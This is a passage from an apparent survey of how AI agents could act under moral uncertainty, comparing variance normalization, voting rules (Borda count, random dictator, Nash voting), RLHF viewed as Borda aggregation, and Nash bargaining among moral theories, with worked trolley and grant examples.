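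Another possibility is to fix the set at the start of a plan, using all the policies available at that point. This prevents the bad outcome in Gustafsson's example, but the agent's later choices then depend partly on options it can no longer reach. Gustafsson rejects this approach and asks why the starting point should have any special authority. His objection is serious for anyone who thinks the scale should follow from the structure of the decision. It is weaker against a designer who sets the scale directly, since that scale would be the same whichever options were open at the start.

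### Learning the scale and the policy together

A learning agent makes many small choices in a row, so it isn't obvious which options it should calculate a spread over. Ecoffet and Lehman propose an answer and test it in their grid worlds. The agent can move in four directions, and the trolley takes the side track only if the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork. The agent observes what is on each square, its own credences and the number of people $X$, which varies randomly between 1 and 10 from episode to episode.

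Their algorithm is called Variance-SARSA, after a standard method that learns from the sequence of state, action, reward, next state and next action. For each theory $i$ it learns an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the total future choiceworthiness if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its current policy from then on. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw new credences at random.
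2. In each state, subtract from every $Q_i(s,a)$ the theory's average $\mu_i(s)$ over the available actions.
3. Divide the result by the theory's estimated spread $\sigma_i$, multiply by its credence, and add up the results for all theories.
4. Take the action with the highest total. Early in training, take a random action about 10% of the time, and reduce this to zero by the end.
5. Move each $Q_i(s,a)$ towards the choiceworthiness just received plus the estimate for the next action the agent actually takes.
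6. Move the estimate of $\sigma_i^2$ towards the variance of $Q_i$ over the actions in the current state.

The spread that the algorithm estimates is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and the average is over the states the agent visits. Small neural networks estimate both $Q_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for any credences, so a designer who changes the credences later doesn't have to train the agent again.

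The spread depends on the policy in two ways, as the guard problem shows. First, the agent's later actions change how much its present choice matters on each theory. Suppose four people are on the track, and consider only the choice of whether to lie to the guard. If the current policy pushes the man after lying, the utilitarian scores for lying and not lying are −1 and −4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If it doesn't push him, both scores are −4 and the standard deviation is zero. Second, the policy determines which states are included in the average. The state in which the agent can push the man has high stakes on both theories, but it is included only if the agent sometimes lies.

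Because the algorithm averages over episodes with different numbers of people, it keeps the information about stakes that narrow normalization loses. If one treats the classic trolley problem as a single choice between two acts, the utilitarian gap between them is $X-1$ and the deontological gap is always 1. The root mean square of the utilitarian gap is about 5.2 when $X$ varies evenly from 1 to 10. The agent should therefore switch when $C(X-1)/5.2$ exceeds $1-C$, where $C$ is its credence in utilitarianism. This requires a credence of about 84% with two people on the track and about 37% with ten. The trained agents also switched at lower credences in utilitarianism as $X$ increased, and boosting deontology didn't change their behavior.

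If the spreads are constant, the method is a fixed linear weighting, as the second section noted. Ecoffet and Lehman rely on an earlier result by Russell and Zimdars that learning the $Q_i$ separately and adding them with constant weights is equivalent to learning one $Q$ for the summed reward. The algorithm therefore settles on a policy if the spreads settle, as they did in all the trolley experiments. Once the policy has settled, and if the estimates are exact, every action it takes maximizes the weighted sum of the policy's own values. This is the standard condition for optimality, so the policy is optimal for the reward $\sum_i (C_i/\sigma_i)W_i$.

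But the weights in that reward result from training. If the designer raises the credence in utilitarianism from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent may behave differently, and this may change the spreads. The weights therefore need not change in the same proportion as the credences.

### The doomsday experiment and a policy that never settles

The weights also depend on which actions the environment offers. In another grid world, Ecoffet and Lehman added a square to the classic trolley problem that triggers a doomsday event, scored at −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The trained agent never triggered the event, but in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing.

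Treating this problem as a single choice too gives a rough size for the effect. The doomsday option raises the standard deviation to about 140 for utilitarianism and about 4.5 for deontology. With ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching rises from about 37% to 78%. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because the grid worlds have more states and actions than a single choice, and Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once and present the results as qualitative.

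Ecoffet and Lehman argue that removing dominated options before calculating the spreads wouldn't work if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favored doomsday, since no option would then dominate doomsday. They suggest counting only actions that the current policy takes, but leave this for future work. Their alternative method, in which the theories compete with limited voting budgets, was unaffected by the doomsday option but has other faults.

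They also construct an example in which the spreads never settle. The agent has equal credence in two theories and starts in state $s_0$. Action $a_0$ leads to state $s_1$ and is worth 0 on theory 1 and 100 on theory 2. Action $a_1$ leads to state $s_2$ and is worth 100 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2. In either state the agent then faces a second choice, and the theories agree about which action is better but disagree about how much the choice matters. In $s_1$ the variance of the scores is 4 on theory 1 and 100 on theory 2, and in $s_2$ it is 100 on theory 1 and 4 on theory 2.

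Suppose the current policy takes $a_0$. The agent then visits $s_0$ and $s_1$ equally often and never visits $s_2$. The variance in $s_0$ is 2,500 on both theories, so the averages are

$$\sigma_1^2 = \frac{2500+4}{2} = 1252, \qquad \sigma_2^2 = \frac{2500+100}{2} = 1300.$$

Theory 1 has the smaller spread and therefore slightly more weight, about 50.5%. Theory 1 favors $a_1$ in $s_0$, so the agent switches to $a_1$. Now that the agent visits $s_2$ instead of $s_1$, theory 2 has the smaller spread, so the agent switches back to $a_0$ and continues to alternate forever.

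If either set of weights were frozen, the agent would have a definite best policy. The cycle arises because each policy produces weights under which the other policy is better. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a policy that takes each action half the time would be stable, since the spreads would then be equal. They outline a variant of the algorithm that can learn such policies and conjecture that it always settles. With equal spreads, however, the two actions tie, so a fixed linear weighting gives the agent no reason to randomize evenly between them. An agent that recalculates its scales must randomize evenly to remain stable, because any other mix would change the weights again.

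### What "once normalized" has to mean

The claim that the expected-choiceworthiness rule is a fixed linear weighting "once the theories are normalized" is therefore true only if the normalization gives each theory one positive number that doesn't depend on the available options or on the policy the agent is learning. The range, the variance and the fixed sum all qualify if a designer calculates them over a reference set and then keeps them fixed. For Variance-SARSA, a designer could measure the spreads under a reference policy, such as one that moves at random, and keep them constant while the agent learns. This would end the cycle above, and a doomsday square added afterwards would not affect whether the agent switches.

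The choice of reference set matters just as much when the weights are frozen. If a designer normalizes by variance over push, switch and do nothing, the agent switches when ten people are on the track, whether or not the disaster is available as a fourth option. If the designer includes the disaster in the reference set, the agent does nothing in both cases, and eight more people die than if it had switched. Both agents have fixed weights and equal credences, and they differ only because of which options the designer counted.

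Another way to get fixed numbers, which Ecoffet and Lehman mention, is to assume that a common scale exists but is hard to find. A researcher could ask human experts for choiceworthiness values directly, or ask them what an agent should do under moral uncertainty and infer the scale from their answers. For example, if experts with equal credence in both theories thought the agent should switch for ten people but not for five, the weight on utilitarianism would have to lie between 1/9 and 1/4. The inference works only if the experts' answers fit a single weighting, and it would fail if their answers changed when the disaster was added to the list.

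## Voting among theories

Voting rules let an agent act on several theories without putting their scores on a common scale. Some rules use only each theory's top-ranked option, some use its whole ranking, and one has the theories bid for actions from a limited budget. Each rule discards some of the information in the scores or allows votes that misrepresent it, so there is no general reason to expect the resulting choices to fit one fixed weighting, or even to lie on the Pareto front.

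### Following the favourite

Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, the agent picks any option that its most credible theory permits. This is a fixed linear weighting, with a weight of one on the favourite and zero on the rest, until new evidence changes the favourite. Because the other theories have zero weight, the agent can choose an option that is not on the Pareto front. If the favourite theory is indifferent between two options and another theory forbids one of them, the agent may take the forbidden one for no benefit.

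MacAskill and colleagues describe a repair by the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, in which the next most credible theory breaks the tie, and so on down the list. If each theory ranks the options still tied, the choice stays on the Pareto front. But this rule gives more credible theories lexical priority, which no fixed weights reproduce when the stakes have no limit. The repair also has to handle two equally credible favourites. Otherwise, someone evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, because each act is permitted by one of the two views. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by ruling out the theory he violated most recently, so what he may do on Thursday depends on what he did on Wednesday.

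A more serious problem is how to count theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. If she follows her favourite theory, she will kill. She then learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different theories that agree about this case, with 30% credence in each. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids killing. A weighted sum avoids this because theories that score the options alike count for their combined credence. Gustafsson and Torpman treat two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a case in which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves real people with tiny credences in very many theories. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, so she would have to follow utilitarianism even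 when all 98 conflicted with it.

One could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, a rule MacAskill and colleagues call My Favourite Option. Its choice doesn't depend on how theories are counted, and it can select a dominated option only in a tie. But it has no fixed weights. With two options, it is a majority vote by credence, so it has the same circular preferences as narrow normalization in the earlier example with theories R, S and T.

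### The Borda count

Both rules ignore how theories rank the options below first place. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks them in that order, 34% in one that ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. Under both rules, she should convict, although theories with 65% of her credence rank conviction last and all three theories rank a retrial first or second.

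The Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting theorist, uses the whole ranking. An option's Borda score on theory $i$ is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent weights these scores by credence and chooses the option with the highest total:

$$B(A) = \sum_i C_i\,\big(\text{number below } A \text{ on } i \;-\; \text{number above } A \text{ on } i\big).$$

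For Julia, the retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60.

The scores in the formula depend on which options are available, even though the formula looks linear. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a trolley case in which the agent considers three theories. Utilitarianism ranks switching first, then pushing, then doing nothing. One Kantian theory ranks doing nothing first and ties switching and pushing for last, while a subtler one ranks doing nothing first, then switching, then pushing. The agent then notices that it can flick the switch left or right, which makes no moral difference.

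| Option | Utilitarianism (40%) | Simple Kantian (30%) | Subtle Kantian (30%) | Total | Total with two switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 each |
| Do nothing | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Push | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

Both Kantian theories rank the duplicate below doing nothing, which adds 0.6 to doing nothing's score. Utilitarianism ranks the duplicate above doing nothing, which subtracts 0.4. Doing nothing therefore overtakes switching. No fixed weighting that ranks switching strictly above doing nothing in the first problem can reverse that order in the second.

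The Borda winner is never dominated by another option on the list, because a dominating option would score at least as high on every theory and higher on one, but it can be dominated by a lottery. An example is the trolley case with 2.2 people on the main track, equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, and an added option of switching clumsily, which scores −2.1 on utilitarianism and −2 on deontology. Both theories rank clumsy switching just below careful switching and above their own worst act. Careful switching now has a Borda score of 1, pushing and doing nothing 0, and clumsy switching −1, so the agent switches carefully. But a lottery with a 1/5 chance of pushing and a 4/5 chance of doing nothing is better than careful switching on both theories. If the agent may use lotteries, the Borda choice is therefore not on the Pareto front and does not maximize any weighted sum of the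 two theories' scores.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the Borda count only for theories that rank options without any fact about how much better one is than another. Their main argument is that an agent who becomes more confident in a theory shouldn't end up with a choice worse according to that theory. Many voting theorists prefer rules that elect the option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote, whenever one exists. Hervé Moulin proved that all such rules can violate this requirement about confidence. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, a military commander uses such a rule with four options and five theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the rule replaces her choice with an option that the same theory ranks lower.

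Among the familiar rules, only those that give points for each position in a ranking satisfy the condition. Of these, only Borda's points satisfy a further axiom, which requires all the options to be tied if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option equally likely to be the better one. This is a strong assumption. With equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, pushing, switching and doing nothing all get a Borda score of zero, however many people are on the track. Someone might reasonably prefer switching because neither theory ranks it worst. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this would be the equivalent of risk aversion for rankings, and that an agent who is neutral about risk when it has numbers should also be neutral when it has only rankings.

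To handle duplicate options, they give each option a size and add up sizes instead of counting options, as they do for variance voting. If the three acts each have size 1/3 and the two versions of switching share one of those thirds, switching scores about 0.17 and doing nothing 0.13, the same as before switching was split in two. They dismiss the usual complaint against the Borda count, that voters can gain by lying about their rankings, because the agent already knows each theory's ranking and could only deceive itself.

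### Choosing a theory at random

A random dictator rule draws one theory at random, with each theory's probability equal to its credence, and takes the option that theory ranks highest. According to Ecoffet and Lehman, it is the only random voting rule that satisfies a set of axioms from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which are closely related to those of the economist Kenneth Arrow.

The random dictator rule is usually off the Pareto front. With ten people on the main track and equal credences, the agent is equally likely to push or do nothing, for an expected −5.5 on utilitarianism and −2 on deontology. Switching is better on both, at −2 and −1. No weights, fixed or otherwise, make the lottery optimal, so the rule fails even the weak reading. The loss can be larger, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's example, where two theories each score their own favourite act at 100 and the other's at 0, and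 both score a third act at 99. A random dictator with equal credences never takes the third act, so it gets an expected 50 on each theory.

Repeating the draw at every step is dangerous because the agent will probably draw even an improbable theory eventually. Suppose an agent has 0.1% credence in an anti-technology theory that favours shutting down the internet forever, which would be a catastrophe according to the other theories. The chance of drawing that theory is 0.1% with one draw, but if the agent draws at every step, it rises to about 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99.99% after 10,000. The agent could instead draw once at the start and follow the chosen theory's policy throughout. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would help much in practice, since different teams would deploy many agents, and each agent would draw at the start and again whenever its credences were revised.

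### Voting with budgets

Ecoffet and Lehman's own voting method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget for an episode. At every time step, each theory casts a vote of any size for or against each available action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. It then deducts the absolute size of each vote, or in some experiments its square, from the theory's budget, and scales down a theory's votes if the deduction would exceed that budget.

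Each theory has its own neural network, which learns to vote to maximize that theory's total choiceworthiness, given how the other theory votes. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own votes. The votes are thus strategic and need not reflect how strongly a theory favours an action.

Credence multiplies the votes instead of the budgets because multiplying the budgets would make the result depend on how one counts theories. Suppose casting v votes uses v² of a theory's budget, and utilitarianism has a budget of 0.6 and deontology 0.4. Utilitarianism can cast √0.6 votes (about 0.77) and wins against deontology's √0.4 (about 0.63). If deontology is split into two versions that agree about the case, each with a budget of 0.2, their votes add up to about 0.89 and they win.

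In the classic trolley problem, the theory with more credence determined the action under Nash voting regardless of the stakes, whether the switch would save one extra person or nine. The agent makes only one morally important choice in this problem, so each theory uses its whole voting budget on it. The outcome is the same as under My Favourite Theory, and giving the leading theory a weight of one reproduces it.

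When each episode contained two trolley problems and one budget, the agents became partly sensitive to the stakes. The number of people on the track in the second problem was unknown during the first, so saving votes could be worthwhile when few people were at risk. This behaviour is more sensible but harder to copy with fixed weights. The agent's choice in the second problem can depend on how much of the budget each theory has left, which isn't included in either theory's scores. A fixed weighting that ranks one act strictly higher in that problem does so whatever happened in the first.

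When the options were to push, switch or do nothing, Nash voting chose to push or do nothing, and chose the compromise of switching only in what Ecoffet and Lehman call minor artifacts. This is because, if each vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size, a theory with a budget of 1 can widen the gap between two actions by at most 1, before weighting by credence. At 60% credence, utilitarianism can put pushing 0.6 ahead of everything else. Deontology, with the other 40%, can close at most 0.4 of that gap, even if it gives up on doing nothing and votes for switching.

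The agents sometimes compromised after Ecoffet and Lehman changed the training to hide which theory each side was facing. In training, each side played utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial theory that scored pushing at −1 and switching at −4. In the test, where utilitarianism always faced deontology, the agent occasionally compromised by switching. With squared costs, it also switched near the boundary between pushing and doing nothing, but those runs were so unstable that Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the apparent compromise to faulty training.

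The doomsday option distorted variance voting but didn't change the outcome of Nash voting, because no theory needed to use votes to block an option that no other theory favored.

Nash voting often failed to settle. For the unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman chose from 20 snapshots of training the one they judged to best represent the equilibrium. When they combined two problems per episode with three acts per problem, the behaviour never settled, and they aren't sure a stable equilibrium exists.

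Ecoffet and Lehman conjecture that Nash voting doesn't stay on the Pareto front, but the question is open. One reason they give is that Nash equilibria in general can leave every player worse off than some other outcome. Another is Arrow's theorem, which implies that a deterministic voting rule can't always avoid dominated choices and also ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result. Nash voting ignored the irrelevant option in the doomsday experiment, so it may sometimes make dominated choices, though one environment can't establish that it always ignores such options. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the untested possibility that a theory could exhaust the other theory's budget by steering the agent into situations where that theory has a lot at stake.

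### Voting at each step or once over policies

In the guard problem, voting step by step can lead to a dominated policy. With four people on the track and the scores used earlier, lying to the guard without then pushing the man is worth −4 on utilitarianism and −0.5 on deontology, while doing nothing is worth −4 and 0. Lying is therefore worse on deontology and no better on utilitarianism, so doing nothing scores higher under any positive weights.

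An agent under the illusion of control makes this mistake over a wide range of weights. Let $w$ be the weight on utilitarianism and $1-w$ the weight on deontology. At the first step, lying appears to gain 3 lives under utilitarianism and loses 0.5 under deontology, so the agent lies if $3w > 0.5(1-w)$, or $w > 1/7$. At the second step, pushing gains 3 under utilitarianism and loses 4 under deontology, so the agent pushes only if $w > 4/7$. If $w$ is between about 14% and 57%, the agent lies and then doesn't push.

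Correct forecasts of the next step remove the illusion, but they don't always prevent a dominated policy. Suppose a charity's agent decides on three grants in turn and divides its credence equally among three theories. Each grant is worth 5 on a different theory and −1 on the other two. If the theories vote on each grant separately, two of the three oppose it every time, even with perfect forecasts of the later votes. The agent therefore makes no grants, and every theory gets 0. Making all three grants would be worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 on every theory, so the policy of making none is dominated.

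Voting once over whole policies avoids this. If the agent applies the Borda count to the eight possible policies for the three grants, making all three gets an average score of 1, making two gets 1/3, making one gets −1/3 and making none gets −1, so the agent makes all three. An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness on the given scale also makes all three, and it can decide on each grant separately because each has an average value of 1.

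The list of policies is usually far too long to rank, and it is infinite when lotteries are allowed. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) therefore represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the set of policies a polytope. A policy's Borda score on a theory is the fraction of the polytope's volume that the theory ranks below it. Changing a theory's units or zero point does not change the score, because the ranking of policies stays the same.

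In the trolley case with ten people, the polytope is a triangle that contains every lottery over the three acts. Utilitarianism ranks 89% of these lotteries below switching, and deontology ranks 75% below it. At equal credences, switching therefore scores 0.82 and beats every other lottery, while pushing and doing nothing each score 0.5. The ordinary Borda count gives a tie because rankings of the three acts lack the information about the size of the differences that rankings of lotteries contain.

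The winner under this rule is always on the Pareto front, since a policy that dominated it would have more of the polytope below it. Because lotteries are available, the winner in each problem maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' rewards, but the weights aren't fixed across problems. At 65% credence in utilitarianism, the agent pushes when three people are on the main track, because pushing scores 0.65 and switching 0.59. With ten people, switching scores 0.84 and pushing still scores 0.65, so the agent switches. Under each theory, the rewards for pushing and switching are the same in both problems, and only doing nothing has become worse, so a fixed weighting would have to rank pushing and switching the same way both times.

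### Preference learning as a Borda count

The Borda count also appears, without anyone choosing it, in a common way of training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the chatbot learns to earn that reward. The usual fitting method assumes that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

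$$\frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)}+e^{\hat u(b)}},$$

where $\hat u$ is the learned reward. It uses one $\hat u$ for everybody, even if the raters disagree about what makes an answer good.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what this method learns when something that affects the comparisons, such as the rater's identity, is missing from the data. They prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count, here meaning the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one. If $u_z$ is the utility function of rater $z$, this equals

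$$BC(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u_z(a))\big],$$

where $F_z(x)$ is the share of answers that rater $z$ values below $x$, with ties counting half. The method averages the raters' percentiles, whereas the expected-choiceworthiness rule would average their utilities.

Their main illustration is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Suppose that information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so an average of utilities favours including it. But 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

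Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which options have values between 0 and 1, and a hidden coin toss either doubles the value of any option at 0.8 or above or reduces it to zero, which leaves each option's average value unchanged. By the formula, an option at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as an option at 0.4. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than the average value.

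The two can agree, for example when (roughly) the raters' deviations from the average utility follow the same distribution for every answer, independently of one another. But in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one answer to the other. Theories that only rank options lack the same information, so MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda count for them.

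Later work mostly accepts the result and examines its limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits the faults of the Borda count, including that it can pass over an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, so the voting rule depends on how a company collects its data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a finding by Gölz and colleagues that pooling the raters' comparisons differs from averaging their individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how much their preferences vary.

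A chatbot trained this way maximizes a single reward, but that reward needn't be a fixed weighted sum of what its raters value. Each rater's percentiles depend on which other answers are in the comparisons, so adding poor answers to the data can change the order of two good ones. Human raters, unlike moral theories, can also lie about their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives them a reason to. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses the random dictator as its main example of a rule that gives people no such reason, though this isn't an advantage when the voters are theories.

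## Bargaining among theories

When three theories vote on three grants one at a time, a charity's agent can end up making none of them, although every theory ranks making all three above making none. People in that position would make a deal. Bargaining theory studies which deal they should choose when several would be better for everyone than no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories instead of people. The negotiation is only a metaphor for a formula that takes into account the size of each theory's scores but needs no common scale.

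### The Nash solution

The formula starts from a disagreement point, which gives each theory the score $d_i$ that it gets if there is no agreement. A policy's gain on theory $i$ is $V_i^\pi - d_i$. Among the policies with no negative gains, the agent chooses the one that maximizes the product of the gains, each raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory:

$$\prod_i \big(V_i^\pi - d_i\big)^{C_i}.$$

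The mathematician John Nash proposed the version without exponents in 1950. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four axioms, and only this version satisfies them all: (1) changing a bargainer's units must not change the solution; (2) no other option may dominate the solution; (3) bargainers in identical positions must get the same utility; and (4) removing an option that wasn't the solution must not change the solution. Using credences as exponents drops the third axiom, so more credible theories have more influence.

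Bargaining avoids two problems from earlier sections. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten multiplies every policy's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Splitting a theory with 60% credence into two identical theories with 30% each also changes nothing, because $x^{0.3}x^{0.3} = x^{0.6}$.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the formula with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, and a disagreement point of (0, 0). The bargaining agent takes the middle option whenever its credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. A credence-weighted sum of the same scores selects the middle option over the same range, so choosing a compromise doesn't by itself distinguish the two rules. They differ at a credence of 0.8, where the weighted sum selects the first option, while the bargaining agent takes it with probability 1/3 and the middle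 option otherwise.

### The implicit weights

Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, $\sum_i C_i \log(V_i^\pi - d_i)$. Suppose the agent can use lotteries, and let $g_i$ be the solution's gains, all of them positive. If the agent replaces the solution with another policy, whose gains are $h_i$, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, the gain on theory $i$ becomes $g_i + \varepsilon(h_i - g_i)$. The logarithm then changes at the rate $\sum_i C_i(h_i-g_i)/g_i$. This can't be positive, since the solution is already the maximum, so

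$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{g_i}\,h_i \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{C_i}{g_i}\,g_i.$$

The solution therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' scores, where the weight of theory $i$ is its credence divided by its gain, $C_i/g_i$. Under variance normalization, the weight was its credence divided by its spread, $C_i/S_i$. An agent can measure the spreads before it chooses, but it knows the gains only once it has found the solution.

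If ten people are on the main track, the agent has equal credence in the two theories, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst act, then the agent switches. Switching gains 8 on utilitarianism and 3 on deontology, so the implicit weights are in the ratio 1/8 to 1/3. Utilitarianism's share is therefore 3/11, or about 0.27, which is close to the shares of about 0.3 from the normalization methods.

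The weights depend on which options are available, because the gains do. Hänni and Popper show this with two decisions, each with equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0). In the first, the agent can choose any lottery over two outcomes worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is a fair coin toss, worth 1/2 on each theory, so the implicit weights are 1 to 1. In the second, the outcomes are worth (2, 0) and (0, 1). The solution is again a fair coin toss, now worth 1 on the first theory and 1/2 on the second, so the weights are 1 to 2. A coin toss maximizes a weighted sum only if the two outcomes tie, and in each decision they tie only at the weights given, so no non-zero weighting fits both choices.

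The inconsistency leaves the agent worse off on the first theory and no better off on the second. Together, the two coin tosses have an expected value of 1.5 on the first theory and 1 on the second. Taking the (0, 1) outcome in the first decision and the (2, 0) outcome in the second would have given the agent 2 and 1.

### The trolley case with 2.2 people

The derivation of the implicit weights relies on mixing in a little of another policy, so it fails without lotteries. One example is the trolley case with 2.2 people on the main track, where each theory's worst act again sets the disagreement point, at −2.2 for utilitarianism and −4 for deontology.

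| Choice | Gain on utilitarianism | Gain on deontology | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin between pushing and doing nothing | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

If the agent can't use lotteries, it switches, which no weighting selects. Even with 99.9% credence in one theory, it switches because no other act improves on the disagreement point for both theories. Without lotteries, this disagreement point therefore rules out any act that is worst according to a theory with positive credence.

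If the agent can use lotteries and has equal credences, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push. The implicit weights are 0.5/0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5/2 for the other theory, so utilitarianism's share is 10/13, the one weight at which pushing and doing nothing tie. With credence $C$ in utilitarianism, the agent pushes with probability $C$. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove in general that when two theories rank two options in opposite ways and the disagreement point gives each theory the value of its worse option, the Nash solution is the random dictator's lottery.

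Allowing lotteries lowers deontology's score from −1 to an expected −2. The coin toss doesn't dominate switching, but a lottery with a smaller chance of pushing does.

### What happens without agreement

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Moral theories in one person's head have no such fallback, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose by its results. They consider the worst available score on each theory, the random dictator's lottery, and an outside standard such as doing nothing. The choice matters because an agreement must be at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory, and because a theory that has little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. In the trolley case with ten people and equal credences, the candidates give these results:

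| Disagreement point | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory's worst act | −10 | −4 | Switch |
| Random dictator | −5.5 | −2 | Switch |
| Doing nothing | −10 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Each theory's worst act, with the disaster available | −300 | −10 | Do nothing |

If doing nothing is the disagreement point, no other act is acceptable under deontology. The agent then does nothing, however many people are on the track, unless its credence in deontology is zero.

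In the last row, as with normalization, an option that both theories rank last changes the agent's choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this is a mistake. In their example, a grant-maker named Abdullah receives three serious proposals and a fourth to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. He should choose among the first three as if he had never received the fourth. They would therefore take each theory's worst score from the options on the Pareto front, which excludes both the rat study and the disaster. But they point out that an agent could also measure variances only on the Pareto front, so bargaining has no advantage here. Both repairs are open to Ecoffet and Lehman's objection that a tiny credence in a theory favouring the disaster would put it on the front.

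### One decision at a time or all at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection concerns Jenny, who must make two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. On total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but the choice of donation matters far more. On commonsense morality, supporting the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but the choice about killing matters far more.

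| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over the four plans together, with the worst scores on the Pareto front as the disagreement point, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. That plan gains 19 on each theory, so the weights are 1 to 1. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times, and her expected score is 0 on each theory instead of 9. The two coin tosses require different weights. Killing one gains 1 on total utilitarianism and loses 19 on commonsense morality, so the options tie only if total utilitarianism has 19 times the weight of commonsense morality. The donation options tie only if those weights are reversed.

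Bargaining over everything at once would remedy this, but a plan that covers a whole life is far too complicated to work out, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to pick a smaller set of choices. The expected-choiceworthiness rule avoids the problem if its scale is fixed and the theories agree that the choices are separable, since Jenny can then average the scores for each choice on its own. An agent that recalculates the scale for each decision can still face the problem. With two options and equal credences, for example, normalizing over the choice set leaves Jenny indifferent in both choices.

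Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled place to stop. A rule for moral uncertainty is for someone deciding what to do, so her options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny should compare all four plans because she can easily decide on any of them, but she doesn't have to compare plans for the rest of her life, since she can't decide on every future act now. They call this view decisionism and leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

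Decisionism gives the right answer for Jenny because she faces both choices at once. If the donation came up unexpectedly a year later, she would already have tossed a coin to decide about the killing and would toss another to decide about the money. The rule also makes the weights depend on how far ahead someone can plan, so two people with the same credences and the same scores could act on different weights. A learning agent that chooses a complete policy before it acts is in a better position because it bargains only once, and a single set of weights then explains everything the policy does. The more decisions the policy covers, the less any one of them can shift the weights, so bargaining comes closer to weighted averaging.

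### High stakes at low credence

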